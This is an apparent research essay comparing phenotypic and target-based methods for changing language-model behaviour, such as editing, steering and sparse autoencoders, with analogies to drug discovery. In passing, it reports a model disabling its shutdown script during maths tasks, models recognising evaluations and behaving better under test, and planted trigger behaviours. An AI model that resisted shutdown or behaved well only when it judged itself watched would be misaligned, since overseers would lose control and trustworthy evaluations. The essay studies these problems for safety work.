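Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, then asked whether tracing a particular fact to a particular layer makes that layer the best place to edit it. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, completes correctly. They edited each fact at nine different layers and scored each edit by

(probability after − probability before)/(1 − probability before)

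where the probability is that of the new answer. An edit that raises it from 0.2 to 0.8 scores 0.75.

Tracing was almost useless for choosing which layer to edit. At layer 6, ROME's default, edits were slightly less successful for facts that tracing placed there (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

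These percentages exaggerate the contrast somewhat. ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the layer alone explained an average of 58.5% of the variation. That left much more for tracing to explain, but it still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

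An edit at one layer may override what other layers contribute. Many layers could store a given fact, with the model happening to use only some of them. If so, a successful edit is poor evidence that researchers have found where the fact is stored, because an edit at another layer might have worked equally well. Tracing did help researchers choose which position in the text to edit. It pointed to the last token of the subject's name, where the editing method ROME works better on average than at other positions.

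### Editing the step that looks the fact up

A model may look up a fact in one step and turn it into an answer in a later one. Suppose a toy model uses the same lookup step for every question about an athlete, but separate answering steps for sentence completions and multiple-choice questions. Researchers want it to output that a basketball player plays golf.

| What they edit | Sentence completion | Multiple choice |
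|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Basketball | Basketball |
| The answering step for completions | Golf | Basketball |
| The lookup step | Golf | Golf |

Tracing with sentence completions would give both steps the maximum score, because restoring either one restores the answer. But only the edit to the lookup step carries over to multiple-choice questions.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, tested this idea on three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. To find where the models look up an athlete's sport, they trained probes to predict the sport from each layer's activations. They then fine-tuned only the MLPs in the layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. For comparison, they separately fine-tuned components chosen by causal tracing, randomly chosen components, and the whole model. Every run used the same loss function, and all except the whole-model runs fine-tuned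 the same number of weights.

In the main test, the researchers edited models to give a new sport for 16 or 64 athletes. On multiple-choice questions, lookup edits beat edits at other locations by more than 40% in how often the model gave the new sport. The researchers also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes, then asked about the other half. Learning the first half's sports doesn't help the model guess the second half's, so any recovery suggests that the old facts were still in the model. About 20% of the forgotten information came back after lookup edits, compared with as much as 63% after edits guided by causal tracing.

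The advantage was smaller in other tests. When Guo and colleagues changed every player of one sport to golf, most locations worked about equally well. The retraining test was useful only for the small groups of athletes, because the old answers came back too easily after a whole sport was changed and hardly came back at all in a second dataset of general facts. The researchers also identified the lookup steps by hand, so the method depends partly on their skill.

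The two studies disagree less than they appear to. Guo and colleagues also found that edits guided by tracing were often no better than updating the whole model. Hase and colleagues tested edits mainly on prompts in the same format as the edit, where editing almost any layer worked. The location of the edit seems to matter more when the question comes in a new format or when someone tries to restore the fact. The later BLOCK-EM experiments support this in a different setting, where blocking features that had passed causal tests prevented far more misalignment than blocking random ones.

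The choice of causal test therefore matters to a safety team. A circuit that affects flattery in replies to business plans may only control how the model words that kind of reply. The team would need to show that the circuit affects an earlier step that the model also uses when replying to poems and legal briefs.

### Prompting, fine-tuning and steering on the same tasks

Safety teams usually want to change a model's general habits, and they can often do that without a theory of what causes them. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares methods for changing such habits on two Gemma models, with 2 and 9 billion weights. Each task is to work a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into the model's replies to ordinary instructions.

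A language model rates each reply 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, 3/(1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c*). Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of them gives zero, so a reply that includes the concept but is incoherent scores zero. For each concept, the researchers used five of ten instructions to choose the steering strength and the other five to score it.

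Prompting worked best, followed by fine-tuning. Features from sparse autoencoders did worse than contrastive vectors at both producing concepts and detecting them. ReFT-r1, a new method that trains a single direction for both tasks, was the only activation-based method competitive with prompting and fine-tuning.

The concepts came from descriptions of the autoencoders' own features, which should have favoured the autoencoders. But the rival steering methods learned from labelled examples of each concept, while the autoencoders had learned their features without labels. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled data to select and name the features. The autoencoders then performed almost as well as LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small number of added weights. Much of the earlier gap may therefore have come from using the wrong features. This fits the finding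 that features chosen for their effect on a model's output steer better than those chosen for the text that activates them.

The benchmark provides little evidence about target-based work, because none of its methods starts from a validated cause. A feature labelled "Golden Gate Bridge" is only a candidate cause, because nobody had shown that the model relies on it when it mentions the bridge unprompted. The tasks also suit prompting, since models are good at mentioning a subject on request. A prompt may be much less dependable when a user tries to override it. Wu and colleagues cite this weakness, which fine-tuning shares, as one reason to study steering.

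### Correcting missed medical emergencies

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried four interpretability methods on a higher-stakes task. They gave models 400 short medical cases, 144 of which described a hazard, and counted how many hazards each model recognised. Steerling-8B, which routes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts, detected 51, while the general-purpose Qwen 2.5 7B detected 65. But a probe trained on Qwen's activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.982, so the information seemed to be inside the model.

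The researchers then tried to make the models act on that information. They changed Steerling's concepts, clamped sparse autoencoder features in Qwen, and added two vectors to Qwen's activations. Both vectors came from the difference between cases where the model caught a hazard and cases where it missed one.

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling: hazard concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
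| Steerling: random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: vector at layer 22 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: vector at layer 23 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The Steerling rows cover only physician-written cases, and the vector rows show the most effective strength tested. Changing the hazard concepts did no better than changing random ones. The best setting for the hazard concepts switched them off, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they cause the model to recognize hazards.

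Basu and colleagues conclude that interpretability methods don't reliably correct errors. Their study supports this for the versions they tested, but several design choices weaken the general claim.

The sparse autoencoder was trained only on these 400 cases, and about 1,455 of its 16,384 features were active on each fragment of text, which is far from sparse. Clamping random features also changed nothing, so the intervention may have been too weak to affect any reply.

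The scoring program looked for keywords, so it missed replies that recommended urgent action without using them. With a better program, Qwen's measured detection rate rose from 45.1% to 72.9%, or from 65 hazards to about 105. Qwen may therefore have detected roughly 40 of the 79 hazards counted as missed, in which case there was no error for an intervention to correct.

The reported gap of 53 percentage points between Qwen's "knowledge" and its behavior is an AUC minus a detection rate, and the two measure different things. A model could rank every hazardous case above every harmless one, for a perfect AUC, and still recommend urgent care in only half of the hazardous cases because its threshold for doing so is high.

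Other choices favoured the interventions. The researchers made the layer-23 vector from the same hazard cases they used to test it. The main comparison also leaves out the 256 harmless cases, so a vector that made the model call everything urgent would have scored very well. At half the strength that worked best, the layer-23 vector had a net gain of ten cases, while a random direction had a net loss of six. The researchers ran out of computing time before they could test a random direction at full strength.

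All four methods begin with concepts, features or directions that are associated with hazards, rather than with a circuit that researchers have shown to cause the misses. The results are a reason not to skip target validation, but they don't show how well a validated target would have worked. The main comparison also excludes fine-tuning, so it can't show that a phenotypic approach would have done better.

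### Side effects of acting on a known direction

The remaining assumption is that an intervention aimed at the right part of a model will disturb little else. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, measured this for five steering methods on three models, using 17 datasets that cover subjects such as bias, sycophancy, reasoning and political views. They steered one behaviour at a time and summarised the changes in all the others as

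entanglement = √[(1/*n*) Σ (score after − score before)²]

If four other scores change by 0, 0, 6 and −8 points, the entanglement is √(100/4) = 5. Squaring removes the sign, so an unplanned improvement counts as much as unplanned harm of the same size.

Every method had substantial side effects. Steering models to answer harmful requests also made them more sycophantic. Steering models away from inventing facts moved one model's political answers to the left and another's to the right. One version steered only under certain conditions to limit side effects, but it still left a Llama model more biased and more willing to answer harmful requests. Reasoning scores barely changed, so a team that checked only reasoning would have missed nearly all of these side effects.

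Siu and colleagues divided each method's intended improvement by its entanglement, and no method had the highest ratio in every case. For bias, a method that finds directions from differences between pairs of activations had a ratio of 8.70 in Qwen but 1.40 in Llama. All five methods derive directions from activations on chosen prompts, so the benchmark compares variants of the mechanism-informed approach and has no phenotypic or target-based comparison group.

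In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) examined side effects in more detail. They listed 67 behaviours, from concision to refusal, and made a contrastive vector for each in three models. In each model, between 47 and 52 of the vectors reliably changed the behaviour they were made for. The researchers added each of these vectors at five strengths while the model answered up to 96 prompts. Another language model scored every reply from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours, and the researchers fitted a line to measure how each score changed with steering strength.

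Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a significant side effect, so a vector that steered one behaviour also changed roughly 22 to 33 others on average. The typical significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. Random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points, so general damage to the model can't explain the results.

About 64% of the variation lay along a single axis between elaborate and terse replies, so a vector for initiative also tended to make explanations longer. The researchers may still have found the right direction, because the part of a model that produces one behaviour may help produce others, and even a precise intervention on it will then change them all.

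Researchers sometimes try to predict side effects by checking whether two steering vectors point in similar directions. Across the 67 behaviours, the best of several similarity measures explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. One reason is that steering towards behaviour *A* often affects *B* differently from how steering towards *B* affects *A*. The similarity between the two vectors is the same either way, so it can't predict both effects. In the smallest model, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18 to 26% had effects with opposite signs.

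A different use of the internals worked better. Ong and colleagues learned from unsteered replies how activations at the steering layer relate to activations a few layers later. They expressed this relation as a matrix *P*, trained a probe *r* to detect each behaviour at the later layer, and predicted the side effect of a vector *v* as

(*Pv*)·*r*

Suppose *v* = (1, 0) and *r* = (0, 1). The two are at right angles, so a similarity check predicts no effect. But if the intervening layers turn (1, 0) into (0.5, 2), the predicted effect is 2.

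For the 10% of side effects that it predicted to be largest, this method got the direction of change right 68 to 78% of the time, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. It was less useful for predicting the size of the change, where it did worse than a prediction based only on which behaviours tend to change under any steering. The scores also call for caution because, although a second AI judge agreed closely with the first, people's blind ratings reproduced the judge's ordering on only 4 of 15 prominent behaviours.

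Knowledge of the model's internals therefore helped the researchers predict which behaviours to check for side effects. It did not make the vectors free of side effects, which is the benefit the original argument suggests.

### An experiment that varies only the route

Few of these studies vary how researchers found an intervention while holding the rest constant. Guo and colleagues come closest, using the same loss and matched numbers of weights, but they studied facts. The other comparisons change the kind of intervention and the amount of labelled data as well as how the intervention was found. If fine-tuning beats a sparse autoencoder feature, that may be because fine-tuning can change far more of the model.

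A better experiment would fix the kind of intervention, for example one steering vector of limited size at one layer. Teams would receive the same model, the same example conversations and the same computing budget, and the organisers would assign each team at random to one of three groups:

- The phenotypic group searches for a vector and keeps the one that most reduces flattery on the development prompts.
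- The target-based group proposes a component, tests whether it causes flattery, and chooses the vector that most reduces that component's activity.
- The placebo group receives a component picked at random, with a claim that it causes flattery, and chooses a vector in the same way as the target-based group.

The placebo group tests whether restricting a search is useful in itself. Li and colleagues suspected that it was when they cut connections in GPT-2, because cutting gives an optimiser few ways to damage the model. If placebo vectors turned out as clean as target-based ones, the restriction would explain the benefit.

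Stronger vectors usually have larger side effects, so the organisers should adjust each vector's strength until it halves flattery on the development prompts, and record a failure if no strength achieves this. They would then test all the vectors on fresh prompts of the same kind, in new settings such as poems and legal briefs, and on a long list of other behaviours that no team has seen.

The experiment would need many behaviours as well as many prompts, because a thousand prompts about flattery would test the phenotypic and target-based routes only on flattery. If the route makes no difference, each should win on about 10 of 20 behaviours. The chance that either would win on 15 or more is then about 4%, assuming that the behaviours are independent and there are no ties. The organisers should plant some of the behaviours in the model themselves, so that they know roughly what caused them.

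AI agents could make such an experiment affordable. Chen and colleagues have already run 60 teams of agents, giving half of them a human idea to start from. Effort would be the hardest thing to equalise. Validating a cause takes work that a phenotypic team can spend on trying more vectors, so giving both groups the same budget would test which route is better to fund. To learn whether a validated cause is valuable in itself, the organisers would have to leave the work of validation out of the target-based group's budget.

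### Whether to start with the simplest method

Without such an experiment, researchers have to choose methods on weaker evidence. Some interpretability researchers now recommend choosing a concrete task that stands in for a safety goal and judging methods by their results on it. They suggest starting with the methods that take the least effort, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning or adding a contrastive vector. This is in effect a phenotypic screen, with research methods as the candidates and the task as the assay.

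In the work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, sparse autoencoders did not beat plain steering, despite years of investment in them. In another example, a model solving maths problems sometimes disabled the shutdown script after being warned that it would soon shut down, which looked like self-preservation. Researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that the cause was a conflict between its instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When they added that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. They had tested a causal explanation without examining the model's activations. The same fix did not always work on some other models, so the explanation may not be general.

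One objection is that people who optimise for a stand-in task may lose sight of the real goal. A lie detector could do very well on a benchmark by recognising remarks such as "I should lie now", then miss a model that deceives without making such remarks. Supporters of the task-based approach accept this risk and recommend checking regularly how the task could differ from the goal, testing on different data, and replacing the task when it stops being informative. These precautions help only if someone can think of the relevant difference between the task and the goal.

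A second objection is that important discoveries often come from curiosity, with uses nobody could have predicted. Newton, for example, could hardly have justified mechanics by its results on a two-week task. On this view, a field that rewards quick, measurable gains may stop looking for the deep understanding that would make AI systems reliably safe. Supporters of rewarding such gains usually reply that most progress comes in small steps, that researchers already favour work they find beautiful, and that some should continue with basic research anyway. They also allow open-ended exploration, provided that researchers set a time limit and then test whether their findings predict anything.

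People who expect small improvements to add up to a large reduction in risk have good reason to start with simple methods. There is more reason to study mechanisms if one expects a dangerous system to pass every test its developers can devise, even when methods based on mechanisms do worse on current benchmarks.

Opinions also differ on interpretability's record so far. At least one long-standing critic thinks its disappointing results were foreseeable and that the field gave it too much attention for too long. Wu and colleagues are more hopeful about similar evidence. They found prompting more effective than every existing steering method, but they see ReFT-r1 as a sign that steering can improve and value it for being easier to interpret than a prompt.

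Target-based work is compatible with judging methods by results, but the choice of test can decide which method wins. The advantage of editing the lookup step was clearest with a new question format and after retraining. A team that starts with the simplest method and uses the simplest test may never find out what a better-aimed intervention could have done.

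## Where AI models differ from the systems drugs act on

Since no one has run a direct comparison of the two routes on language models, it is tempting to rely on the record of drug discovery instead. The argument would go like this:

1. Drug discovery and AI safety have the same structure. In both, people change a complicated system that they only partly understand, and they can choose the change by its measured effect or by its action on a suspected cause.
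2. One of these routes did better for drugs.
3. The reasons it did better also apply to language models.
4. So that route should do better for language models.

Either side could use this argument, because target-based discovery leads in one count of first-in-class drugs and trails in the other. Even if the counts agreed, they wouldn't show which route succeeded more often, because they leave out failed projects. For example, if the 78 target-based drugs came from 10,000 projects and the other 33 from 1,000 (invented totals), the success rates would be 0.8% and 3.3%.

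The claim that the same reasons apply to language models is also doubtful. Models differ from patients in at least six relevant ways, and these differences don't all favour the same approach.

### Reaching a target without chemistry

To act on a protein, chemists need a molecule that fits it, survives in the body and reaches the right tissue. Once researchers know which direction to remove from a model's activations, they can remove it with one line of arithmetic. According to the blog Nintil, neural networks are also easier to study than cells. A network has simple parts and a known wiring diagram, and researchers can run any experiment they like on it. Biologists often have to study cells indirectly, and a cell in a dish behaves differently from one in an organ.

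Easy access to a model's internals removes much of the difficulty of target-based work, which favours that approach, but identifying the right target is still hard. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examined 40 candidate features in the model Gemma-2-2B, all of which had passed a check meant to exclude features that merely respond to particular words. An analysis guided by a language model classified none of the 40 as representing reasoning. It classified 36, with high confidence, as responding to things that often accompany reasoning, such as formal sentence structure.

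In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) doubt that searches for the mechanisms behind a model's behaviour will usually succeed. They think an explanation of a paragraph or so is unlikely to capture the behaviour of an advanced model, whose weights take up terabytes. An explanation that short would also leave out rare cases, where risks often arise. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons instead.

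Their objection is stronger against explaining a whole model than against finding one target. Finding *BCR::ABL1* was enough to treat the leukaemia it causes, even though it didn't explain how a blood cell works. Flattery may have one dominant cause, as that leukaemia does, or dozens of small ones. Researchers have to investigate each behaviour separately to find out which is the case.

Medical researchers also have some direct access to the systems they study, since they can delete a gene from mice or from cells in a dish. Even so, researchers published the wrong target for the cancer drug OTS964. Direct access makes a wrong target easier to detect, but someone still has to run the test.

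### Searching with gradients

A drug screen tests only the compounds in its library, whereas an optimiser can adjust billions of weights in whatever direction raises the score. Michael Nielsen, in a passage Nintil quotes, argues that quick trials reduce the need for explanations. A clockmaker who takes months or years to build and test each design needs a theory of which designs are worth trying. AI developers can try trillions of possibilities and keep what works, as long as they can recognise progress.

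This favours the phenotypic route, but recognising progress is harder than it sounds. Suppose that the true and measured effects of the candidates both follow a bell curve, and that the correlation between them is *ρ*. The candidate with the best measurement then has an average true effect of

*ρ* × *m*

where *m* is the average highest value in a random sample of that size, in standard deviations. For 100 candidates *m* is about 2.51, and for a million it is about 4.86. Choosing the best of 100 with an accurate measurement (*ρ* = 0.9) therefore gives a true effect of about 2.3, while choosing the best of a million with a poor one (*ρ* = 0.4) gives only 1.9.

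Something similar may have happened in the search for antibiotics. Jack Scannell and colleagues estimated in a 2022 commentary that researchers got more from testing a few hundred compounds in living animals around 1930 than from testing some ten million against chosen targets around 2000. They suspect that companies adopted fast, cheap tests without realising how much worse those tests were at predicting success in patients. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) notes that the inflation-adjusted cost of research and development per new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, despite huge technical gains.

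Gradients make a poor measurement more damaging than the formula suggests. A random candidate will only by chance score well because of a flaw in the measurement, but an optimiser uses gradients to raise the score and may move straight towards the flaw. Target-based teams have the same problem if they use gradients to lower a probe's reading.

Misleading tests are a familiar problem in medicine. According to *Advancing drug discovery using the power of the human genome*, every drug that enters human trials has shown some benefit in animals or other laboratory models. Yet phase II trials mainly test whether a drug works in patients, and 51% of those conducted between 2005 and 2015 missed their main objective.

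### What counts as one target

A protein has a definite sequence, so two laboratories can check that they are studying the same one. Features in an AI model depend on the method used to extract them, so it is less clear what would make two features the same.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether sparse autoencoders find a set of features that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. To test completeness, they added features from larger autoencoders to smaller ones. Many additions made the reconstructed activations more accurate, so the smaller autoencoders had been missing information. One autoencoder for GPT-2 had a feature for the phrase "make sure", while another with half as many features had no similar feature.

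A second autoencoder, trained on the directions of 49,152 features, broke an "Albert Einstein" feature into parts that included science, famous people and Germany. Its breakdowns are rough, since it explained only 55% of the variation in the directions.

The penalty for using many features at once may encourage features that combine concepts. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can describe every coloured shape with six features, two of them active at a time. A larger one can use nine features such as "blue square", which the penalty favours because only one is active at a time. A team that wants to remove "blue" then has to target one feature in the small dictionary but three in the large one.

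The features an autoencoder learns can also change when only the random starting point of its training changes. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that such runs shared only 30% of their features for autoencoders with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give reasons to worry less. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. On average, a feature had a close match in about 75% of the other runs. Much of the gap between this figure and Paulo and Belrose's may come from the different model and smaller dictionary. Removing features that rarely reappeared also did less harm to the model's predictions than removing a quarter as many of the features that nearly always reappeared.

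Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unreliable features together cover much the same region of activation space in every run. Suppose one run produces the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and another produces (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6, 0). No direction appears in both runs, but both pairs span the same plane, so ablating either pair removes the same part of the activations. A safety team could therefore name the plane as its target.

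One limitation is that Gerasimov and colleagues measured importance on ordinary text. Many of the unreliable features respond to details such as substrings and punctuation. A planted behaviour that begins when a problem starts with "0 + 0" depends on this kind of detail, and could be dangerous while hardly affecting average predictions.

Features can also overlap. In *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues propose that when fine-tuning strengthens one feature, it also strengthens harmful features that point in similar directions. If the cosine between two directions is 0.3, moving the activations 5 units along one moves them 1.5 units along the other. Drugs have a similar problem. Imatinib, for example, inhibits kinases other than its intended target.

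The dispute over units favours the phenotypic approach, because a behaviour score doesn't depend on how researchers divide up a model's activations. Target-based work is still possible, since researchers can test whether a direction or plane in the activations causes a behaviour even if it isn't a basic unit of the model.

### Whether a target survives training

A drug usually does not change a patient's genes, whereas fine-tuning changes the weights that produce the target. A team that locates a target and then trains the model further may have to locate the target again.

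In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) tested this for the direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Many of the harmless requests contained alarming words, as in "How can I kill a Python process?" He trained probes on four base models, which had not yet had chat training, then applied each probe, unchanged, to a chat model and a reasoning model built from the same base.

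The direction had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. One reason is that a probe's score is *w*·*h* + *b*, so moving *h* at right angles to *w* doesn't change the score. Under simple assumptions, when the direction turns by *θ*, a probe should keep a fraction cos *θ* of the separation between the two groups, or 87% for 30 degrees. On the reasoning models, the probes kept 88 to 98%.

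These results concern detection, but the same rotation could matter more for steering. If a direction has rotated by 30 degrees, pushing the activations 10 units along the old direction moves them 8.7 units along the new one and 5 units perpendicular to it. That perpendicular movement could cause side effects even if the old vector still changes the intended behaviour.

Features can also survive but become active in different contexts. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) used autoencoders trained on six base models to reconstruct the activations of the matching chat models, and the unexplained variation rose by only 7 to 9 percentage points. But where the activations of a base model and its chat version differed most, only 10 to 50% of the active features were the same. In one model, only 5 of the 64 features most specific to harmful requests before chat training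 were still among the top 64 afterwards.

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, found a similar contrast in Gemma 3 1B. After fine-tuning on 2,000 reasoning examples, the cosines between old and new values were:

| Layer | Raw activations | Autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.996 | 0.874 |
| 13 | 0.992 | 0.830 |
| 22 | 0.960 | 0.557 |

Chopra takes the fall in the last column as evidence of a real change inside the model. Some of the fall may come from the autoencoder, which sets a feature to zero whenever its value is below a threshold. With a threshold of 1, a fall from 1.02 to 0.98 becomes a fall from 1.02 to 0. Similarly, *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) reports that after repeated training on a model's own output, an autoencoder reconstructed Gemma's activations less accurately, but results on tests of the features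 did not consistently get worse.

The changes from fine-tuning may be concentrated in a few features. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports that after fine-tuning on mathematics, removing the features that had changed most destroyed the model's mathematical ability, while removing random ones did not. Fine-tuning can also weaken abilities a model already had. *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution* describes models that became much worse at recognising concepts unrelated to the new task.

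A behaviour can even move to a new mechanism. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) deliberately removes the directions a model uses to refuse harmful requests and trains it to refuse without them, to give it spare refusal mechanisms. But the same process could let a harmful behaviour return after a team blocks the direction behind it, as happened in BLOCK-EM's long training runs.

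AI safety interventions can stop working after further training, much as drug resistance caused leukaemia patients to relapse on imatinib. But a language model's weights change only when someone trains it, so developers know when to check whether an intervention still works. Both target-based and phenotypic interventions can fail this way, though a team without a target has less idea where to look for the cause.

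### Trials on exact copies

Bringing a drug to market typically takes 10 to 15 years and costs more than 2 billion US dollars, according to *Translating genome-wide association studies at multiple scales*. AI developers can test a steering vector on a language model in an afternoon. They can also run the same prompts on an exact copy of the model without the vector, a comparison that is impossible with patients in a clinical trial.

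Exact copies of a model also make results easier to check. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* cites estimates that independent laboratories cannot reproduce 75 to 90% of preclinical results from high-profile journals. Anyone with the same weights, code and prompts can rerun an AI experiment almost exactly.

Quick trials help both approaches, but probably help the phenotypic approach more. When a failed trial takes an hour instead of a decade, researchers have less need for a theory to choose which trials to run.

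However, the next model may respond differently. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) compares models that answer questions about images, including questions they should decline because the image doesn't show enough. In one test condition, direct preference optimisation led to refusal rates of 40% and 31% in two InternVL3 models and 89% in a Qwen model. A developer who had tested the method only on the Qwen model would have greatly overestimated how well it works on the other two.

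Findings about one model's internals don't always carry over to another model either. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) reports that probes moved from a Pythia model with 70 million weights to one with 160 million worked reasonably well on most datasets, but did poorly on code and on identifying languages until the researchers retrained them.

Patients vary too, but nearly everyone with chronic myeloid leukaemia has the same fused gene. Moving to a new family of models may be more like moving from hamsters to people than from one patient to another. Developers can usually repeat a phenotypic search on the new model, so they rely less on the old result. A target-based team has to validate its target again, although its earlier work may suggest where to start.

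### Models that recognise a test

A language model can read the test it is given and may recognise that it is a test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 often did. It could then behave better because it is being tested, which a tumour in a drug trial can't do.

Selecting models by test score can favour those that recognise tests, which is a serious problem for the phenotypic approach. Suppose one version behaves well in 95% of both tests and real conversations, and another in 99% of tests but 80% of real conversations. A team that sees only test results will choose the second.

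Drug researchers use blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who received the drug, so that expectations don't affect the results. Developers could try to make tests indistinguishable from real use, but a more capable model may notice smaller differences between the two. A target-based team's evidence depends less on how the model behaves in tests, because the team can directly measure whether the suspected cause is still active.

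Models may be able to detect tests that alter their activations, though. In *Steering Awareness* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a model to detect vectors added to its activations, and concluded that the training had redirected an existing pathway. This shows that a model can learn to detect steering, but not that ordinary models do. For now, models' ability to recognise tests is a reason to prefer the target-based approach, provided that the team also checks its target in realistic conversations.

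### What the drug record still supports

Counts of approved drugs are a poor guide to whether phenotypic or target-based approaches will work better for language models. Those counts reflect how hard molecules are to make, how long clinical trials take and when new laboratory tools became available, and AI developers face different constraints.

The case for target validation is much stronger. *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024) estimates that drug mechanisms supported by human genetics are 2.6 times as likely to succeed as those without such support. The advantage was larger when researchers were more confident that they had identified the right gene. *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?* (King, Davis and Degner, 2019) found that genetic evidence more than doubled the chance of approval when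 the causal gene was clear.

Most of this evidence is retrospective. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* warns that it is unclear how much a project would gain from starting with genetic evidence. King and colleagues partly address this by showing that, for conditions caused by a single gene, the association also predicted later successes.

The reasoning behind the figure of 2.6 applies to language models, although the number itself has no particular meaning for them. Acting on a component that has no influence on flattery can't reduce flattery, however easy the component is to reach. A final test is still needed after validation. Only about 10% of clinical programmes end in approval, so most fail even with genetic support.

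Good measurement matters for AI models as it does for drugs, and gradients make it more important. A team with a weak evaluation will probably gain more from making its test conversations resemble real use than from trying another thousand candidates. This applies to both approaches, since a target-based team also needs to know whether removing the cause changed the model's behavior.
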